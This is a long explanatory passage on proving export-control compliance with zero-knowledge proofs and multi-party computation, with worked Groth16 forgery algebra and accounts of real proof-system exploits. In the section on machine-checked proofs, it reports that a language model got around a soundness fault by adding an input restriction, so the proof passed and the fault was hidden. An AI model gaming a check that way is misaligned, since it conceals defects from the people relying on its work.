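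The code also has gaps. The algorithm returns "no" both when a component is present and when the seller's system supplies a faulty path through the tree. A "no" may therefore be a mistake, although a "yes" proves that the component is absent. The search also finds only exact matches, because changing one character of a name leads to a different leaf. In a customer list, one company would be treated as two if its name were written with both "Limited" and "Ltd". Mandala reduced this problem by using the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code for companies, where one was available.

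The most serious gap is that the program that converts the component list into a tree runs before the proof begins, outside the zkVM. TrustBOM relies on periodic audits to check that this program works correctly. *Zero-Knowledge SBOM Proofs* (Ivezic, 2026) therefore describes the result as proof that a package is absent from a committed list, not from the software itself. A seller could commit to a clean list, pass every check and deliver a different program. *VeriSBOM* (Ebrahimi, 2026) adds a proof that the listed components are the ones that official package managers distribute, which makes false entries harder to invent but does not reveal missing ones.

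TrustBOM also depends on RISC Zero, which had a flaw (CVE-2025-61588) that let a malicious prover forge proofs of computations that never took place.

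## Trusted setup, circuit errors and false proofs

The RISC Zero flaw let a prover forge proofs even if the compliance program had no errors. A false proof can pass mainly because someone knows a secret left over from the trusted setup (the one-time generation of public parameters that some systems require), or because the circuit or the software around it contains an error. In either case the bureau's software reports the proof as valid. The proof hides the customer table, so the bureau has no figures in which to notice a mistake.

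### The secret numbers behind Groth16

Groth16, which the cryptographer Jens Groth published in 2016, needs a trusted setup. Its proofs are only 128 bytes long and consist of three values, A, B and C. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected*, an article by a firm that audits zero-knowledge software, gives the equation that the verifier checks. In ordinary numbers it reads:

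A·B = α·β + x·γ + C·δ

The verifier calculates x from the public inputs, such as the root of the customer table and the limit of 12 million. The numbers α, β, γ and δ come from the setup, which publishes each only as a point on an elliptic curve. Nobody knows an efficient way to recover a number from its point. An operation called a pairing lets the verifier multiply two hidden numbers and compare the results, so it can check the equation without knowing them.

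An honest provider doesn't know δ either. It can still find a suitable C, because the public parameters include points that already contain a division by δ, and these combine into the right C only for someone whose values satisfy every constraint in the circuit. A person who knows γ and δ needs no such values. They copy the points for α and β from the public key and use them as A and B, so that A·B cancels α·β. What remains is easy to solve:

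C = −x·γ/δ

A small example uses a field of 101 numbers, with α = 5, β = 7, γ = 1, δ = 10 and x = 23. Dividing by 10 in this field means multiplying by 91, because 10·91 = 910 = 9·101 + 1. The forger sets C = −23·91, which equals 28 in this field. The left side of the equation is 35. The right side is 35 + 23 + 280 = 338 = 3·101 + 35, which also equals 35 in this field. The proof passes, although no customer table exists. The real field has a prime of about 254 bits, but the algebra is the same.

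Better engineering could not remove the possibility of forgery from Groth16, because the argument that the system is zero-knowledge depends on it. That argument uses a simulator, which produces proofs from the secret numbers instead of the customer files. The simulator picks A and B at random and solves for C, and the resulting proofs have exactly the same distribution as honest ones. A forger who knows all four secret numbers can do the same, and no later analysis of the proofs can tell the false ones from the rest.

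### Ceremonies

In a ceremony, several participants create the secret numbers together so that none of them learns the result. For δ, the first participant starts with the point for 1, multiplies it by a secret random number r_1 and passes the new point on. The second multiplies it by r_2, and so on:

δ = r_1·r_2·…·r_n

Afterwards everyone deletes their number. If all participants but one pool their numbers, they still lack one random factor, and without it the product could be anything, so one honest participant is enough to keep the product secret. Each participant also proves that they built on the previous point, because otherwise the last one could discard the earlier contributions and start again with a number of their own.

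Groth16 needs two rounds of trusted setup. zkSecurity explains that different circuits can reuse the results of the first round, but the second is specific to one circuit and produces that circuit's δ parameter.

Real ceremonies have varied widely in size. Zcash, a cryptocurrency that uses zero-knowledge proofs to hide who pays whom and how much, had six participants in its 2016 ceremony. For its next system, in 2017 and 2018, 87 people contributed to the reusable round and about 90 to the round for its circuit. Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency comes from, collected 1,114 contributions in 2020, and Ethereum collected more than 141,000 in 2023. But a high count is weak evidence that the contributions were independent. A thousand contributions from one person's script protect no better than one, and even honest participants don't help if they all run the same program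 and it picks predictable "random" numbers.

The first Zcash ceremony also had a flaw that none of the six participants could have prevented. The parameters included points that the design should have left out, and anyone who noticed them could forge proofs. Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash, found the error in March 2018. The company replaced the system that October and disclosed the flaw in February 2019, but nobody knows whether anyone had used it.

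A regulator's ceremony could be much smaller than Ethereum's. Anyone who contributes a random number and deletes it doesn't need to trust the others, so the bureau, the chip exporter and any foreign authority that will rely on the proofs should all take part. If two rival cloud providers and a university also joined, those who use the proofs would find the group more convincing than a crowd of anonymous volunteers. The provider's circuit has only a few thousand constraints, so each contribution would take seconds on a laptop, although preparing a clean computer and destroying it in front of witnesses would take longer.

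The bureau could also run the setup alone, which would protect it from forgers but let it forge proofs itself. A provider taken to court over a false proof could then say that the bureau had made it, which would make the proof much weaker evidence.

### Choosing a setup

Groth16 requires the second round of its setup ceremony to be repeated whenever the circuit changes, but not every rule change affects the circuit. In the data-centre example, the limit and the country list are public inputs. The bureau could lower the limit from 12 million to 10 million TPP without changing the circuit. Raising it to 20 million would require a new circuit, because the room remaining under the limit could then need more than the 24 binary digits the circuit allows for it. Adding a country requires no new circuit if the list has a spare place, which the designer can provide by entering an existing country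 twice. A second exemption, such as one for weather forecasting, would add a column to the table and require a new circuit.

In its usual form, PLONK (2019) has a universal setup, so one ceremony serves every circuit up to a fixed size. Transparent systems have no setup secret. They derive their parameters from public values by a procedure anyone can repeat.

| Setup | Example | Proof size | New ceremony when the rule changes | Resists quantum computers |
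|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per circuit | Groth16 | 128 bytes | yes, if the circuit changes | no |
| Universal | PLONK with elliptic curves | about 0.5 KB | no, up to the fixed size | no |
| Transparent, elliptic curves | Halo 2 | about 5 KB for a small Zcash payment | no ceremony | no |
| Transparent, hash functions | STARKs | often hundreds of KB | no ceremony | probably |

A large quantum computer could calculate the hidden numbers from the points on the curve, and its owner could forge proofs in any system that relies on their secrecy. It would not expose the customers' data in old Groth16 proofs, because these proofs contain no information about the data. The danger is to soundness, so a bureau that can show when it received a proof could still trust it if it arrived before such computers existed.

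Proof size matters most on blockchains, where every byte costs money and thousands of computers store it. It matters little to a regulator. If the provider sent a proof every hour at 0.28 MB, the size Nguyen and colleagues measured for their smallest query in TrustBOM, the proofs would total about 2.5 GB a year. The bureau therefore has little reason to accept the risks of a ceremony and could require a transparent system. It would still have to check how the final proof is produced, because developers often shorten a large STARK proof by wrapping it in a Groth16 proof, which requires a ceremony.

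### Two projects that skipped the ceremony

The first known thefts through forged proofs resulted from a skipped step in the setup, not from dishonest participants. Early in 2026, two projects were found to have left out the second round. Both used snarkjs, a common program for setting up Groth16. It initially sets γ and δ to the same placeholder value, the point for 1, and relies on at least one participant to randomise δ. If nobody does, γ and δ stay equal, and a forger can use C = −x, which anyone can calculate from public data without knowing a secret. In the field of 101 numbers, −23 is 78, so 35 + 23 + 78 is again 35.

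Veil, a copy of Tornado Cash, let people deposit 0.1 ether and withdraw it later with a proof that they had made some deposit. An attacker forged 29 proofs in a single transaction and took the whole pool of 2.9 ether, worth roughly $5,000. zkSecurity reports that two rescuers emptied Foom, a lottery, before a thief could, using 10 forged withdrawals on one blockchain and 30 on another to take more than 99.9% of the tokens on each. It values the tokens at about $1.4 million to $1.5 million. Rekt News' *Blockchain Security Brief* (2026) gives $2.26 million and says attackers were draining Foom until rescuers stepped in. One of the rescuers works for zkSecurity, so its account of who took the tokens is first-hand but not impartial.

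Anyone could have found the error by comparing two lines of the public key. The blockchain analysis firm Dedaub later made this comparison across many networks and found no other affected verifier with significant money or recent activity. Auditors understandably missed the error, because clients often ask them to examine the circuit but not the installation. zkSecurity said it would insist on reviewing both from then on. The bureau would also have to check that the key its software uses is the one the ceremony produced.

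### The Orchard flaw

By then, Zcash had stopped using setup ceremonies, at least for new designs. In May 2022 it opened Orchard, a pool of coins whose owners and amounts stay hidden. Orchard uses Halo 2 and was the first Zcash pool without a trusted setup, according to Blockhead's *Zcash founder discloses critical Orchard forgery flaw fixed by emergency hard fork* (2026). Four years after the launch, a flaw came to light that would have let anyone create coins in the pool out of nothing.

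Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026), in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability*, describe the error as an "under-constrained element" of the circuit. In one step, the circuit multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by a number. A prover could put a false point into this step and still pass the check. OSV's *GHSA-ww9q-8r59-xv46* (2026), an entry in a database of software flaws, attributes the error to a missing copy constraint, a rule that a value in one place of the circuit must equal the value in another. The entry rates the severity at 9.3 out of 10.

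The same omission would let a provider prove a false total in the data-centre circuit. The circuit uses each customer's TPP twice, once to recalculate the hash tree and once to add up the total. Suppose D has lost its exemption and the real total is 13.3 million. If no constraint forces the two values to be equal, the provider can enter 6.2 million for A in the tree, where it has to match the published root, and 2 million in the sum, which lowers the total to 9.1 million. The root still matches, every number is in its permitted range, and the proof passes.

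Shielded Labs, one of several groups that develop Zcash, had hired the security engineer Taylor Hornby in April 2026 to look for such errors. Anthropic released its Opus 4.8 model on 28 May. Hornby used it to examine the Orchard circuit and found the flaw the next day. With the model's help, he also wrote a complete exploit, which produced unlimited counterfeit coins on a private test network. The developers disabled all Orchard transactions at about 02:00 UTC on 2 June and switched on a corrected circuit a day later. Zcash's price fell by more than 40% in the two days after the disclosure, as The Block's *ZEC jumps 12% as Zcash nears mathematical proof against hidden counterfeit bugs* (2026) reports.

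Nobody could then be certain that all existing coins were genuine. In 2010 someone used an error in Bitcoin to create 184 billion bitcoins, but the amounts were public and others noticed immediately. In Orchard, a payment with counterfeit coins consists of encrypted data and a valid proof, like every other payment. The proof is valid under the old circuit because it satisfies all of that circuit's constraints.

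Wilcox and colleagues think that earlier misuse is unlikely. They argue that some of the world's best cryptographers had missed the flaw for years and that Hornby had better tools than most attackers. This is a reasonable guess about who could have found the flaw, but it comes from people with a stake in Zcash. It may also worry readers that Hornby, an expert using a newly released model, found the flaw in about a day. Wilcox and colleagues themselves advise users not to rely on their assessment.

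They proposed a better safeguard, which Zcash activated on 28 July. Coins can now leave Orchard but not enter it, and a "turnstile" stops withdrawals once their total reaches the amount publicly deposited. This works because amounts are visible when coins enter or leave the pool. If counterfeit coins exist, they cannot raise the total supply, but the last honest owners to withdraw might get nothing. The turnstile also does not identify the forged coins. About 40,000 coins had moved to the new pool, called Ironwood, on the first day, and 3.6 million were still in Orchard, according to The Block's *Zcash activates Ironwood upgrade, launching new shielded pool after Orchard vulnerability* (2026).

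### Errors in libraries, verifiers and the Fiat–Shamir method

*SoK: What Don't We Know?* (2024), by Stefanos Chaliasos and colleagues, examines 141 vulnerabilities in proof systems and their applications. Nearly all the circuit errors were missing constraints. One such error, from 2019, could have let an attacker drain Tornado Cash. The developer had used the operator that only assigns a value instead of the one that both assigns and constrains it.

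Ordinary tests rarely catch missing constraints in a circuit. A test runs the normal software, which fills in the right values, so the proof passes even if no constraint forces them to be right. Only someone who deliberately enters wrong values will notice the error. A cloud provider could therefore run an unsound compliance circuit for years without seeing a failure.

A circuit can also be correct and rely on a faulty library. zkSecurity's *AI meets Cryptography 2* describes such a case in OpenVM, a zkVM like RISC Zero. One of its libraries checks pairings, the operation behind Groth16 and some digital signatures. A full check would raise a number f to an enormous power, so the library takes a shortcut. The prover supplies two helper values, c and u, and the program only confirms that

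f·u = c^λ

where λ is a fixed exponent. The shortcut works only if u belongs to a certain smaller set of numbers. The library never checked that. A prover could choose c = 1 and u = 1/f, and both sides would equal 1 for any f, including one from a false claim. The repair consisted of checking that three components of u are zero.

OpenVM's own proving system was sound, and programs that did not use this library were safe. But if a company register signed its statements with a pairing-based signature, and the provider's program used the library to check it in OpenVM, the provider could have forged a signed statement that customer C's parent is in Ireland, and the program would have accepted it. OSV's *CVE-2026-46669* (2026) rates the flaw at 8.7 out of 10. zkSecurity found it with its own AI auditor in a scan that took more than nine hours, after general-purpose models with simpler instructions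 had produced only false alarms.

The verifier's software can also contain errors. OtterSec's *Unverified evaluations in Dusk's PLONK* (2026) describes one in Dusk, a cryptocurrency with a market value of about $60 million. PLONK circuits contain public values called selectors, which determine which constraint applies at each step. Dusk's verifier took from the proof four values calculated from the selectors and never compared them with its own key. A prover could therefore have supplied values that cancelled the constraints, and so could have created any amount of the currency. This kind of error is awkward for a regulator because it lies in the program that the bureau runs, not in anything the provider wrote.

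In the Fiat–Shamir method, the prover gets its random test points from a hash function. Developers sometimes forget to include a value in the hash, which lets the prover adjust that value after seeing the test points. In June 2025, zkSecurity found a related mistake in the part of the Solana blockchain that handles confidential transfers.

Also in 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov showed that a proof system can accept false proofs even when its code is correct. Their paper, *How to Prove False Statements*, attacks a proof system based on the well-known GKR protocol. Cryptographers argue that Fiat–Shamir is secure by treating the hash function as if it gave truly random answers. But a hash function is a program, and a circuit can run it. The three researchers designed a circuit that calculates in advance the test that will be applied to it, and uses the answer to make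 false values pass. They could do this with any hash function. For any ordinary circuit and any false result, they could also build a second circuit that computes exactly the same function but lets them prove the false result.

Nobody would write such a circuit by accident. The attack matters when the prover can influence the circuit, because testing the circuit on examples would show nothing unusual. The bureau or someone it trusts, not the provider, should therefore write the compliance circuit, publish it and reject proofs for any other version, even one that a provider presents as a faster equivalent.

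### Machine-checked proofs

After the Orchard flaw, the Zcash developers turned to formal verification because they wanted more than another round of reviews. In formal verification, people write a mathematical proof that a design has a certain property, and a computer checks every step. A large circuit may require proofs of thousands of small statements. Project Tachyon, one of the groups involved, says AI has cut the work from years to weeks.

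zkSecurity (2026) produced an early version of such a proof during a one-week audit in June. Its two consultants rebuilt the main Orchard circuit in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and proved that the rebuilt circuit accepts only what the Zcash specification permits. The proof has no unfinished steps, but it assumes the number of points on the elliptic curve without proving it.

zkSecurity is frank about the gaps. People and language models translated the circuit by hand, and no tool confirmed that the Lean version matched the real code, so the consultants might have proved something about a slightly different circuit. They had also not reviewed every intermediate specification. One of their own findings illustrates the danger. A hash component of Orchard's library gives a prover too much freedom when the input is empty. That stood in the way of the proof, and the language model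 got around it by requiring an input of at least one piece. The proof went through and the fault disappeared from view. Orchard never hashes an empty input, so no harm came of it. zkSecurity nevertheless thinks that its method would very probably have exposed any serious gap in the circuit as a whole, and was working on a version with an automatic link to the code.

By the time Ironwood opened in July, the developers had completed a formal verification of the new pool, which keeps Orchard's corrected circuit with small changes. Sean Bowe, a Zcash developer, said the work had eliminated "all sources of undetectable counterfeiting bugs". This claim does not cover bugs that can be detected later. CoinMarketCap's *ZEC Jumps 12% as Zcash Nears Proof Against Counterfeit Bugs* (2026) reports the team's reasoning that only an error in the specification can stay hidden forever. If the software wrongly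 accepts a bad proof, the proof remains on the blockchain, and a corrected program will reject it when somebody replays the history. But a proof that satisfies a faulty specification will pass every time. The developers therefore concentrated on the specification and left software errors to other methods.

The verification also does not protect Ironwood from quantum computers, because the pool still depends on elliptic curves. The Zcash Protocol Developers (2026) have only changed the format of new coins so that owners could later move them to a quantum-resistant system, which nobody has designed yet.

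A formal proof guarantees only the statement it proves. Symbolic Software (2026) reports three bugs in the verified part of libcrux, a cryptographic library from the company Cryspen, and one of them was a wrong specification. The two firms are in an open quarrel, so the report's tone needs some discounting, but a proof checker cannot catch a wrong specification. The developers of SP1 Hypercube, another zkVM, used Lean to check its core against the official description of the processor it imitates. In its comments on the project, the Ethereum Foundation takes the modest view that even a proof with many assumptions is useful, because it shows security experts which parts still need their attention.

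A cryptocurrency's central requirement, that nobody may create coins from nothing, is easy to agree on, but the export rule is harder to specify. Proving in Lean that the data-centre circuit accepts only totals of up to 12 million TPP would be a modest job because the circuit is small. However, the proof would not show whether the bureau meant the threshold to apply to each customer or to all customers combined.

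### Standards

A regulator usually avoids such questions of detail by pointing to a standard. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes standards for encryption and hash functions but has none for general zero-knowledge proofs. In 2023 and 2025 it published drafts of a call for "threshold" schemes, which split a secret key among several holders. The call also invites zero-knowledge proofs, but it is meant to gather designs for public study, and a standard could follow only later. ZKProof, a group of researchers and companies that has met since 2018, maintains a reference document with common terms and recommended practice. The group can advise a regulator but has no power to certify a product.

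The bureau therefore faces a difficult choice of hash function even for a small circuit. NIST has approved SHA-256, but one SHA-256 hash takes tens of thousands of constraints, far more than a hash with Poseidon, which NIST has not approved. The provider's circuit could handle the extra constraints, but NIST's approval doesn't protect against a bad implementation. zkSecurity warns that the ready-made SHA-256 components in Halo 2's library have serious soundness faults. Orchard doesn't use them, so the audit left them out. A provider that chose them because NIST has approved SHA-256 would be building its hash tree from faulty components.

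### Checking again after a flaw

A custodian that discovers a mistake in its method can repeat the check on its archived files. A bureau that has received only proofs has no files to recheck, and how much it can recover depends on where the flaw was.

If the error was in the verifier's software, as with Dusk, and the bureau has kept the proofs and their public inputs, it can check them again with the corrected program, and the false ones will fail. If someone has leaked the secret numbers of a Groth16 setup, every proof from that setup becomes doubtful. If the circuit lacked a constraint, the old proofs still pass, but they show only that the provider satisfied a weaker condition than the law required.

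In the last two cases, the bureau can recheck old reports because each published root still commits the provider to that day's customer table. The bureau can demand a new proof about the old root, made with a new setup or a corrected circuit. A provider that put 6.2 million in the tree but 2 million in the sum cannot produce one. Orchard's flaw lasted about four years. A provider reporting daily over that period would have published about 1,460 roots, and at a few seconds per proof it could redo all the proofs within a few hours.

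This works only if the provider has kept every table and the random numbers that went into the hashes. A provider that has deleted them looks the same as one that cheated. The bureau would thus have to require providers to store the tables and accept at least that exception to the goal of a check that leaves no files behind.

The bureau could also make forgery harder from the start by asking for two proofs of the same statement, from different proof systems and with circuits written by separate teams. A cheating provider would then need a flaw in both, and for a check this small the extra work is slight. Zcash's turnstile is harder to copy because it relies on public records of the amounts entering and leaving the pool. The nearest equivalent for a data centre is the chip exporter's record of how many chips it delivered, which limits the total TPP but doesn't show which customers have a parent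 in a listed country.

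## Checks across several companies with secure multi-party computation

A provider can prove its own total because it has all the figures. But the threshold of 12 million TPP also applies to linked data centres, whose owners may be rivals. Suppose three companies each own one data centre, and a network joins the sites into one cluster. Provider 1 supplies 5.0 million TPP to customers whose parent companies are in listed countries, Provider 2 supplies 4.5 million and Provider 3 supplies 3.1 million. Each can prove that it is below the threshold, but their combined total of 12.6 million is above it.

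Companies already sell clusters of this kind. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a service that presents two data centres 83 kilometres apart as a single cluster. WhiteFibre sells the service, but it runs in QTS data centres and over Zayo's fibre, so no single company supplies the whole cluster. It is unclear whether the bureau would add up sites with different owners. The definition that Morrison Foerster reports depends on how the sites are networked, "including through digital links", and does not mention ownership, although the firm addresses its advice to operators of several sites. Given this uncertainty, a cautious provider will want to know the sites' joint total.

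The providers have good reasons not to exchange their figures. Provider 2 could use Provider 1's figure to estimate how much Provider 1 depends on Chinese customers and then try to win those customers over, and competition law may forbid rivals to share such information. If the bureau collected the three figures, it would become the custodian. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) avoids both problems.

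### Adding and comparing hidden numbers

In units of 100,000 TPP, the three figures are 50, 45 and 31, and the limit is 120. The providers agree to calculate with whole numbers and keep only the last four digits of every result. Each provider splits its figure into three shares, picking two at random and choosing the third so that the last four digits of the sum of all three equal the figure. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other two providers.

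| | Share for Provider 1 | Share for Provider 2 | Share for Provider 3 | Sum, last four digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider 1's figure | 3172 | 8045 | 8833 | 0050 |
| Provider 2's figure | 6620 | 1587 | 1838 | 0045 |
| Provider 3's figure | 0934 | 4719 | 4378 | 0031 |
| Sum of the column | 0726 | 4351 | 5049 | 0126 |

The 6620 that Provider 1 receives from Provider 2 is a random number. Even if Providers 1 and 3 pool their shares, they lack 1587, and without it Provider 2's figure is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 9,999.

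Each provider now adds up its own column. If they published the three sums, everyone could calculate the total of 126, or 12.6 million TPP, and subtract their own figure from it. The providers therefore keep the sums secret and calculate only whether the total is above the limit.

Bogetoft, Christensen and colleagues, in *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live*, describe a practical way to do this. Adapted to the example, it starts with the number

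v = 256 + total − 121

If the total is above 120, v is at least 256, and otherwise it is smaller. The providers therefore need only the binary digit of v that stands for 256. Here v is 261, but the providers hold it only as shares.

Next, they jointly create a random number r that none of them knows, as shares of its binary digits. They use it to hide v and reveal only

a = 4096 + v − r

The 4096 keeps the result positive. If r is 2731, then a is 1626. The providers add r back to a in binary, keeping r's digits and all the carries split into shares. The result is 4357, which is 4096 + 256 + 4 + 1. They reveal only the digit for 256, which is 1, so they learn that the total is above the limit. If the total were 115, v would be 250 and the digit would be 0.

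In such a small example, the value of a can occasionally give a hint about v, because r is not much larger than v. Bogetoft and colleagues used 32-bit figures and much longer random numbers, which reduced the chance of a hint to about one in eight billion.

Each party can add its shares without talking to the others, but a carry depends on whether two digits are both 1, and checking that requires multiplying hidden numbers. Bogetoft and colleagues used Adi Shamir's method of sharing, which makes this easier. It hides a number as the height at which a random line crosses the vertical axis and gives each of three parties one point on the line. Two points determine the line, but one point alone reveals nothing about the height. If each party multiplies its shares of two hidden numbers, the results give three points on a parabola, which are enough to determine where it crosses the axis. That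 height is the product of the hidden numbers. The parties then exchange messages to turn their results into new shares on a line. The whole comparison takes fewer than ten rounds of messages.

The disadvantage is that any two of the three parties can reconstruct every figure, whereas the shares in the table protect Provider 2 even if both its rivals collude. Other protocols can multiply shares like those in the table, but they need more computation.

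An answer of "above" doesn't determine which provider should apply for a licence or drop a customer. The obvious rule, that every provider cuts by the same percentage, would reveal the total, because a cut of 4.8% implies that the total was 12.6 million. The providers would have to agree in advance on how to respond.

### Matching customers against a secret list

The bureau may also have a list of suspected front companies that it does not want to show to any provider. This is a private set intersection problem, in which two parties want to find the entries their lists have in common and learn nothing about the others.

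Exchanging plain hashes would not keep the names secret, because anyone with a good graphics processor could hash the names of all the world's registered companies in about a second and look for matches. A hash that also depends on a secret key prevents this, but then somebody has to apply the key to the provider's customer names. Oblivious evaluation lets the key holder do this without seeing the names.

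In a small example, every result is the remainder after division by 23. Suppose a customer's name hashes to 2. The provider picks a random exponent, 4, and sends 2⁴ = 16 to a key server. The server raises 16 to the power of its secret key, 7, and returns 18. The provider removes its own exponent by raising 18 to the power of 3, which gives 13. (The exponents 4 and 3 cancel because 4·3 is 12 and powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps.) The result equals 2⁷, the keyed hash of the name. The server receives only 16, which could stand for any name. The bureau has hashed its own list with the same key, so the customer is on the list if 13 is among its hashes. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can calculate the key from the results.

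The designers have to decide who learns about a match. A provider that learns of one has "knowledge" under the export rule and has to act, but it can also warn the customer. If only the bureau learns of the match, the provider has disclosed that customer's name to the bureau, though not its whole customer list. As with TrustBOM, the key server has to limit the number of requests so that nobody can test one name after another, and the method finds only exact matches. The bureau can add common spellings to its list, but near matches still need human review.

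Homomorphic encryption is another way to calculate with hidden data. It lets anyone add encrypted numbers without decrypting them, and in its full form it lets them run any program on the numbers. The three providers could encrypt their figures with the same public key and send them to one server, which would calculate an encrypted "above" or "below". This needs far fewer messages than secret sharing, so it suits cases where many small companies send data to one powerful server. However, comparisons are slow, and whoever has the decryption key can also decrypt the individual figures. The usual remedy is to split the key among several holders, but the providers must then trust them not to collude, as in MPC. Secret sharing is simpler for three numbers and one comparison.

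### What the parties have to trust

Cryptographers distinguish two kinds of dishonest participant. A semi-honest one follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages, perhaps with the help of others. A malicious one sends whatever it likes. The best guarantees that a protocol can give depend on how many of the participants collude:

| Colluding participants | If they are semi-honest | If they are malicious |
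|---|---|---|
| fewer than a third | inputs stay secret, everyone gets the right answer | the same |
| at least a third, but fewer than half | the same | the same, with a reliable way to broadcast messages |
| half or more, but not all | the same, under standard cryptographic assumptions | inputs stay secret and nobody accepts a wrong answer, but some may get none |

Many practical protocols provide weaker guarantees than this because stronger ones take more computation. In a protocol with only semi-honest security, for example, a single participant can subtract 10 from its share of the sum, lowering the total from 126 to 116 without anyone noticing. Protocols with malicious security detect such tampering, for instance by attaching a secret checksum to every share.

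The last cell of the table follows from a proof that Richard Cleve published in 1986. He showed that when two parties try to toss a fair coin by exchanging messages, one of them can always bias the result by stopping early. With r rounds of messages, the possible bias is at least on the order of 1/r, so more rounds can reduce it but not remove it. In practice, one party learns the answer first. Provider 1 might see "above", disconnect and blame the network before the other two learn anything. The bureau can make this pointless by treating an unfinished check as failed and requiring a new run with the same inputs.

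Participants can still learn something from the answer itself, especially if they collude. Providers 1 and 3 would know that they supply 8.1 million together, so they could infer from the answer "above" that Provider 2 supplies more than 3.9 million. If they repeated the check about seven times with invented figures of their own, they could work out Provider 2's figure to the nearest 100,000.

Even a protocol with malicious security cannot stop a participant from entering a false figure and then following every step. Provider 3 could bring the total down to the limit by understating its figure by only 600,000 TPP, or about 38 H100 chips, and the others would have no reason to object. Inputs signed by an outside issuer can limit such lies.

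### Who runs the computing nodes

The companies that supply the data can send shares of it to a few servers, or nodes, which do the computing and are run by organisations that are unlikely to collude. When there are thirty providers instead of three, this avoids the messages that each extra node would add.

The computing nodes have to be under the control of different people. *Practical Applications of Secure Multiparty Computation* (Talviste, 2015) describes a system that Estonia's association of information technology companies used in 2011 to compare its members' finances. Three member companies hosted the nodes, but one person administered all of them because of a lack of staff, and could have reconstructed every figure. After two rounds, the association's board decided that it didn't need the extra privacy and switched to a more open method.

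If the bureau ran one of the nodes, at least one participant would want to detect a total above the limit, but the providers would have more reason to worry about their secrets. With Shamir's sharing among three nodes, the bureau would need only one other node's shares to reconstruct all their secrets, and it might obtain those shares with a subpoena. The operators could reduce this risk by deleting the shares after each run and by placing a node outside US jurisdiction.

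A bureau that runs no node needs some other reason to believe the answer. It could ask all the nodes to sign the result, but colluding nodes could sign a false one. A better method combines MPC with a zero-knowledge proof. Each provider publishes the root of its customer table, as it would for a check on a single data centre. The nodes then use MPC to produce a joint proof that the totals in the three tables add up to at most 12 million. If all the nodes collude, they can still expose the figures, but they cannot produce a valid proof for tables that add up to 12.6 million. Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh tested such joint proofs in 2022 and found that, on a fast network, protection against a malicious minority added almost nothing to the time a single prover needs.

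### The Danish sugar-beet auction

Danish farmers were the first to use MPC on a large scale for a practical purpose. When the European Union cut its support for sugar beet, farmers needed to trade their production contracts so that production could move to those who could still grow beet profitably. An auction required somebody to collect the bids, which would reveal how well each farm was doing. Danisco, Denmark's only sugar beet processor, could have used this information against the farmers in price negotiations. But the farmers couldn't run the auction without Danisco, because some contracts served as security for debts to the company. According to Bogetoft and colleagues, hiring a consultancy would have been very expensive, and the two sides would still have had to agree on how it should protect the data.

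They also considered a secure hardware device but noted that it would hold all the bids in readable form and that somebody would have to install, update and back it up.

Danisco, the beet growers' association DKS and a research project called SIMAP each ran a node. Before the computation, 1,229 farmers stated how much they would buy or sell at each of 4,000 possible prices, and their computers split the bids into encrypted shares. On 14 January 2008, a representative of each organisation started the computation with a USB stick and a password. The nodes added up supply and demand and searched for the price at which the two met. Each comparison halved the range of possible prices, so about 12 comparisons were enough. Talviste reports that the computation took about 30 minutes, most of it spent on decrypting shares. About 25,000 tons of production rights changed hands.

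The system protected the bids only against semi-honest nodes and did not check whether farmers had tampered with the bidding software. Bogetoft and colleagues considered this sufficient because none of the three organisations seriously suspected the others of sabotage, and the organisations mainly wanted to avoid being responsible for the data. A customer check needs stronger protection because it exists precisely because the regulator suspects some of the participants.

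Danisco and the growers still had to agree on the auction's trading rules, such as what to do if no price matched supply and demand exactly, and the researchers had to provide the technology. Partisia, a company co-founded by one of the auction's designers, says the auction took place every year until 2015, when it was no longer needed.

### The Estonian tax-fraud prototype

In 2013 the Estonian government wanted companies to report their invoices so that the Tax and Customs Board could detect fraud. If one company reports a purchase and its supplier reports no matching sale, the supplier may be hiding income. The board estimated that it was losing more than 220 million euros in value-added tax a year. But the president vetoed the law, partly because it would have created a database of almost all of Estonia's business secrets.

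In response, Bogdanov, Jõemets and colleagues built a prototype, which they describe in *How the Estonian Tax and Customs Board Evaluated a Tax Fraud Detection System*. Companies would split their invoices into shares for three nodes, and the board would see only a risk score for each company. It could then ask for the detailed records of suspicious companies. The researchers proposed three hosts for the nodes: the board itself, the Estonian Traders Association and a government agency that maintains official registers. The association and the agency could refuse to take part if the board asked for an unusual number of analyses.

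Developers without special training in cryptography built the prototype in 3.5 person-months and tested it on generated data. The researchers estimated that processing a month of real data, about 50 million transactions from 80,000 companies, would take ten days on hardware costing 20,000 euros. The board's existing checks took three days. The researchers expected to make the system about ten times faster.

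Another objection, besides speed, was that the board would have had to show the Traders Association its methods of detecting fraud, which its analysts were used to keeping secret. This is because every node in such a system must be given the program it runs. The director general liked the idea of more openness but said it would require major changes in how the board worked. Meanwhile, parliament revised the law, the president let it pass, and the board went ahead with an unencrypted database. The prototype never went into service.

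The bureau would face the same conflict if it wanted to use an MPC system to look for suspicious patterns among cloud customers. The bureau can keep a list of names secret by entering it as data, but everyone who runs a node can see any rule written into the program.

Estonian officials did accept MPC for another project. *Students and Taxes* (2016) reports that researchers used it in 2015 to link real tax and education records and find out whether students who work are less likely to graduate on time. The data included about 16 million tax records and 200,000 education records, according to Talviste. Two government agencies and Cybernetica, the company that developed the software, ran the nodes. This project was easier because nobody needed to hide a statistical method from the people being studied.

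### The Boston wage-gap study

The Boston Women's Workforce Council, founded by the city's mayor in 2014, wanted to measure pay gaps using employers' own records. In *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities*, Lapets, Jansen and colleagues report that no third party was initially willing to risk holding the raw salary data. Boston University then offered a system in which it would never see that data.

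Each employer adds up its salaries by gender, ethnicity and type of job and masks every total by adding a large random number. It sends the masked totals to the university's server, along with the random numbers, which it encrypts so that the university can pass them to the council but cannot read them. If three employers have totals of 20, 30 and 40 and choose the random numbers 517, 288 and 906, the university receives masked totals of 537, 318 and 946, which add up to 1,801. The random numbers add up to 1,711, and the difference of 90 is the true total. The method assumes that both organisations follow the protocol and do not collude. If they compared the individual entries, they would know every employer's figures.

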